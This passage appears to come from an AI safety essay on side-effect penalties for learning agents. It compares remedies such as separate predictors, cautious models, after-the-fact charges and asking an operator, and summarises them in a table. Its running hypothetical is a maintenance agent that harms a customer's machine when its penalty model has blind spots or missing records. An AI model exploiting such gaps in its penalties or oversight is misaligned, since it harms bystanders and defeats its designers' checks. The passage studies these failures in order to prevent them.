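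*Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman, 2019) avoids the need to know other agents' goals. Its agent estimates what reward it would get itself in the other agent's place. This works if the two have similar goals. A maintenance agent that earns reward only for getting parts by Friday would not count taking one from a customer's machine as a harm.

Knowing the customer's goals doesn't tell the agent what the contractor will do, so a model that leaves out the contractor's reaction still predicts no loss for the customer. This problem didn't arise in the workshop, because the first agent learned from experience that included the second agent's behaviour.

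Rewarding the agent for others' average value satisfies the condition for free information, because the average is the same before and after learning. The version that counts only harm may not satisfy it, because if $V$ already averages a possible gain and a possible loss, the two cancel until the agent learns which will happen, as in the forklift example. The designer can avoid this by treating the two reactions as separate value functions.

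### Choosing among the remedies

| Remedy | What it requires | Blind spots it reaches | Does it reward learning? | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate predictor | Information that the agent can't influence, and at least as much as the agent has | Reactions that the predictor's data cover | Yes, if the predictor gets the same facts automatically | No finished system |
| Most cautious model | A plausible model that includes the reaction | Reactions that an average plays down | Yes, unless the cut-off drops a model | Ten-option task without other agents |
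| Default charge | A reliable sign that somebody is unpredictable | Gaps that the model can recognise | Yes, if the charge is high enough | None found |
| Charge afterwards | Protected records and a known detection rate | Anything that somebody detects | Only if detection is high enough | SafeLife, with full detection |
| Asking first | A person who can foresee the reaction | Reactions that this person thinks of | Yes, if silence is not cheaper | Proofs for an ideal agent |
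| Others' own goals | Knowledge of what others want, and a forecast of what happens to them | Losses that the agent's own abilities don't show | Usually | Small grid worlds |

A designer can combine these methods. For the maintenance agent, a separate predictor could load whatever references exist and assume a careless contractor where there are none. The agent could then ask the operator about an unknown contractor, or fetch the part. Inspectors could check a random sample of nearby machines after each job and add what they find to the predictor's next training set. An empty file would no longer lower the penalty. The contractor could still cause a kind of damage that none of the models include, which would add nothing to the penalty until an inspector happened to look for it.
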